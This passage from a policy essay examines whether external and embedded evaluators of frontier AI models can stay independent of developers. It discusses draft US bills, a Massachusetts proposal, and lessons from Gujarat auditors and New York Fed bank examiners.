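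The first of these goals may be met before the second. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers can freely choose and pay these auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. AI evaluators may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, since many of them care about the risks and would lose their reputation if someone exposed a false report. But a developer that wants an easy audit only needs to find one lenient firm.

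Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) described a confidential draft bill that Anthropic proposed to members of Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test developers' models periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the disasters named in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

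A flat fee removes the crudest incentive, but an evaluator may still hope that the developer will hire it again. In Gujarat, the regulator's partners chose the auditor and set the fee. The duty to report within 72 hours is more promising because the developer can't keep the finding to itself. However, under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. If an independent evaluator found a serious danger below that threshold, the government could do nothing about it under the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

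Massachusetts may require independent AI testing before Congress does. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the state Senate passed a bill requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

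### Could evaluators inside the company be captured too?

The draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress published around the start of December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues reported that these evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Two competing bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Celeste Maloy, the draft's only Republican sponsor, wanted "an outside set of eyes" on the companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office.

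The proposal is meant to give evaluators an insider's knowledge and an outsider's independence. Government evaluators would see a model while engineers could still change it, and the company could not fire them or withhold a bonus. Testing models before internal use would also cover dangers like the Hugging Face break-in, which a check before public release misses. Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz.

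American banks have had government examiners on their premises for decades, and those examiners have not always stayed independent. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its failures as a supervisor. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

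Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that it had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and later alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. If it is true, her own independence was not enough, because her superiors at the regulator could overrule her. A company in Goldman's position could then avoid a finding by influencing the superiors, without influencing the examiner.

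Evaluators inside an AI company would face some stronger pressures than bank examiners. They would rely on the company's engineers to explain systems that few other people understand, and the company could offer them a far higher salary than the government pays. Friendship and shared work might also lead them to see the facts as the company does. Discussing an earlier White House plan for reviewing models, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argued that a working group can't be independent if it designs the reviews with the companies under review.

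Some of these pressures are easier to reduce for government employees than for a company's own staff. The American nuclear regulator, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, limits how long an inspector can stay at one site. An AI regulator could do the same, and could make evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they had tested. But an evaluator who moves every two years may leave just after learning how the company works, and a long waiting period could discourage the best candidates from applying.

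A second team could also repeat a random sample of the embedded evaluators' tests, as the college engineers did in Gujarat. If the embedded evaluators at one company regularly found fewer problems than the second team found in the same model, their supervisors would have an early sign of capture. Congress would have to fund both teams and give the second one access to unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still working on the draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
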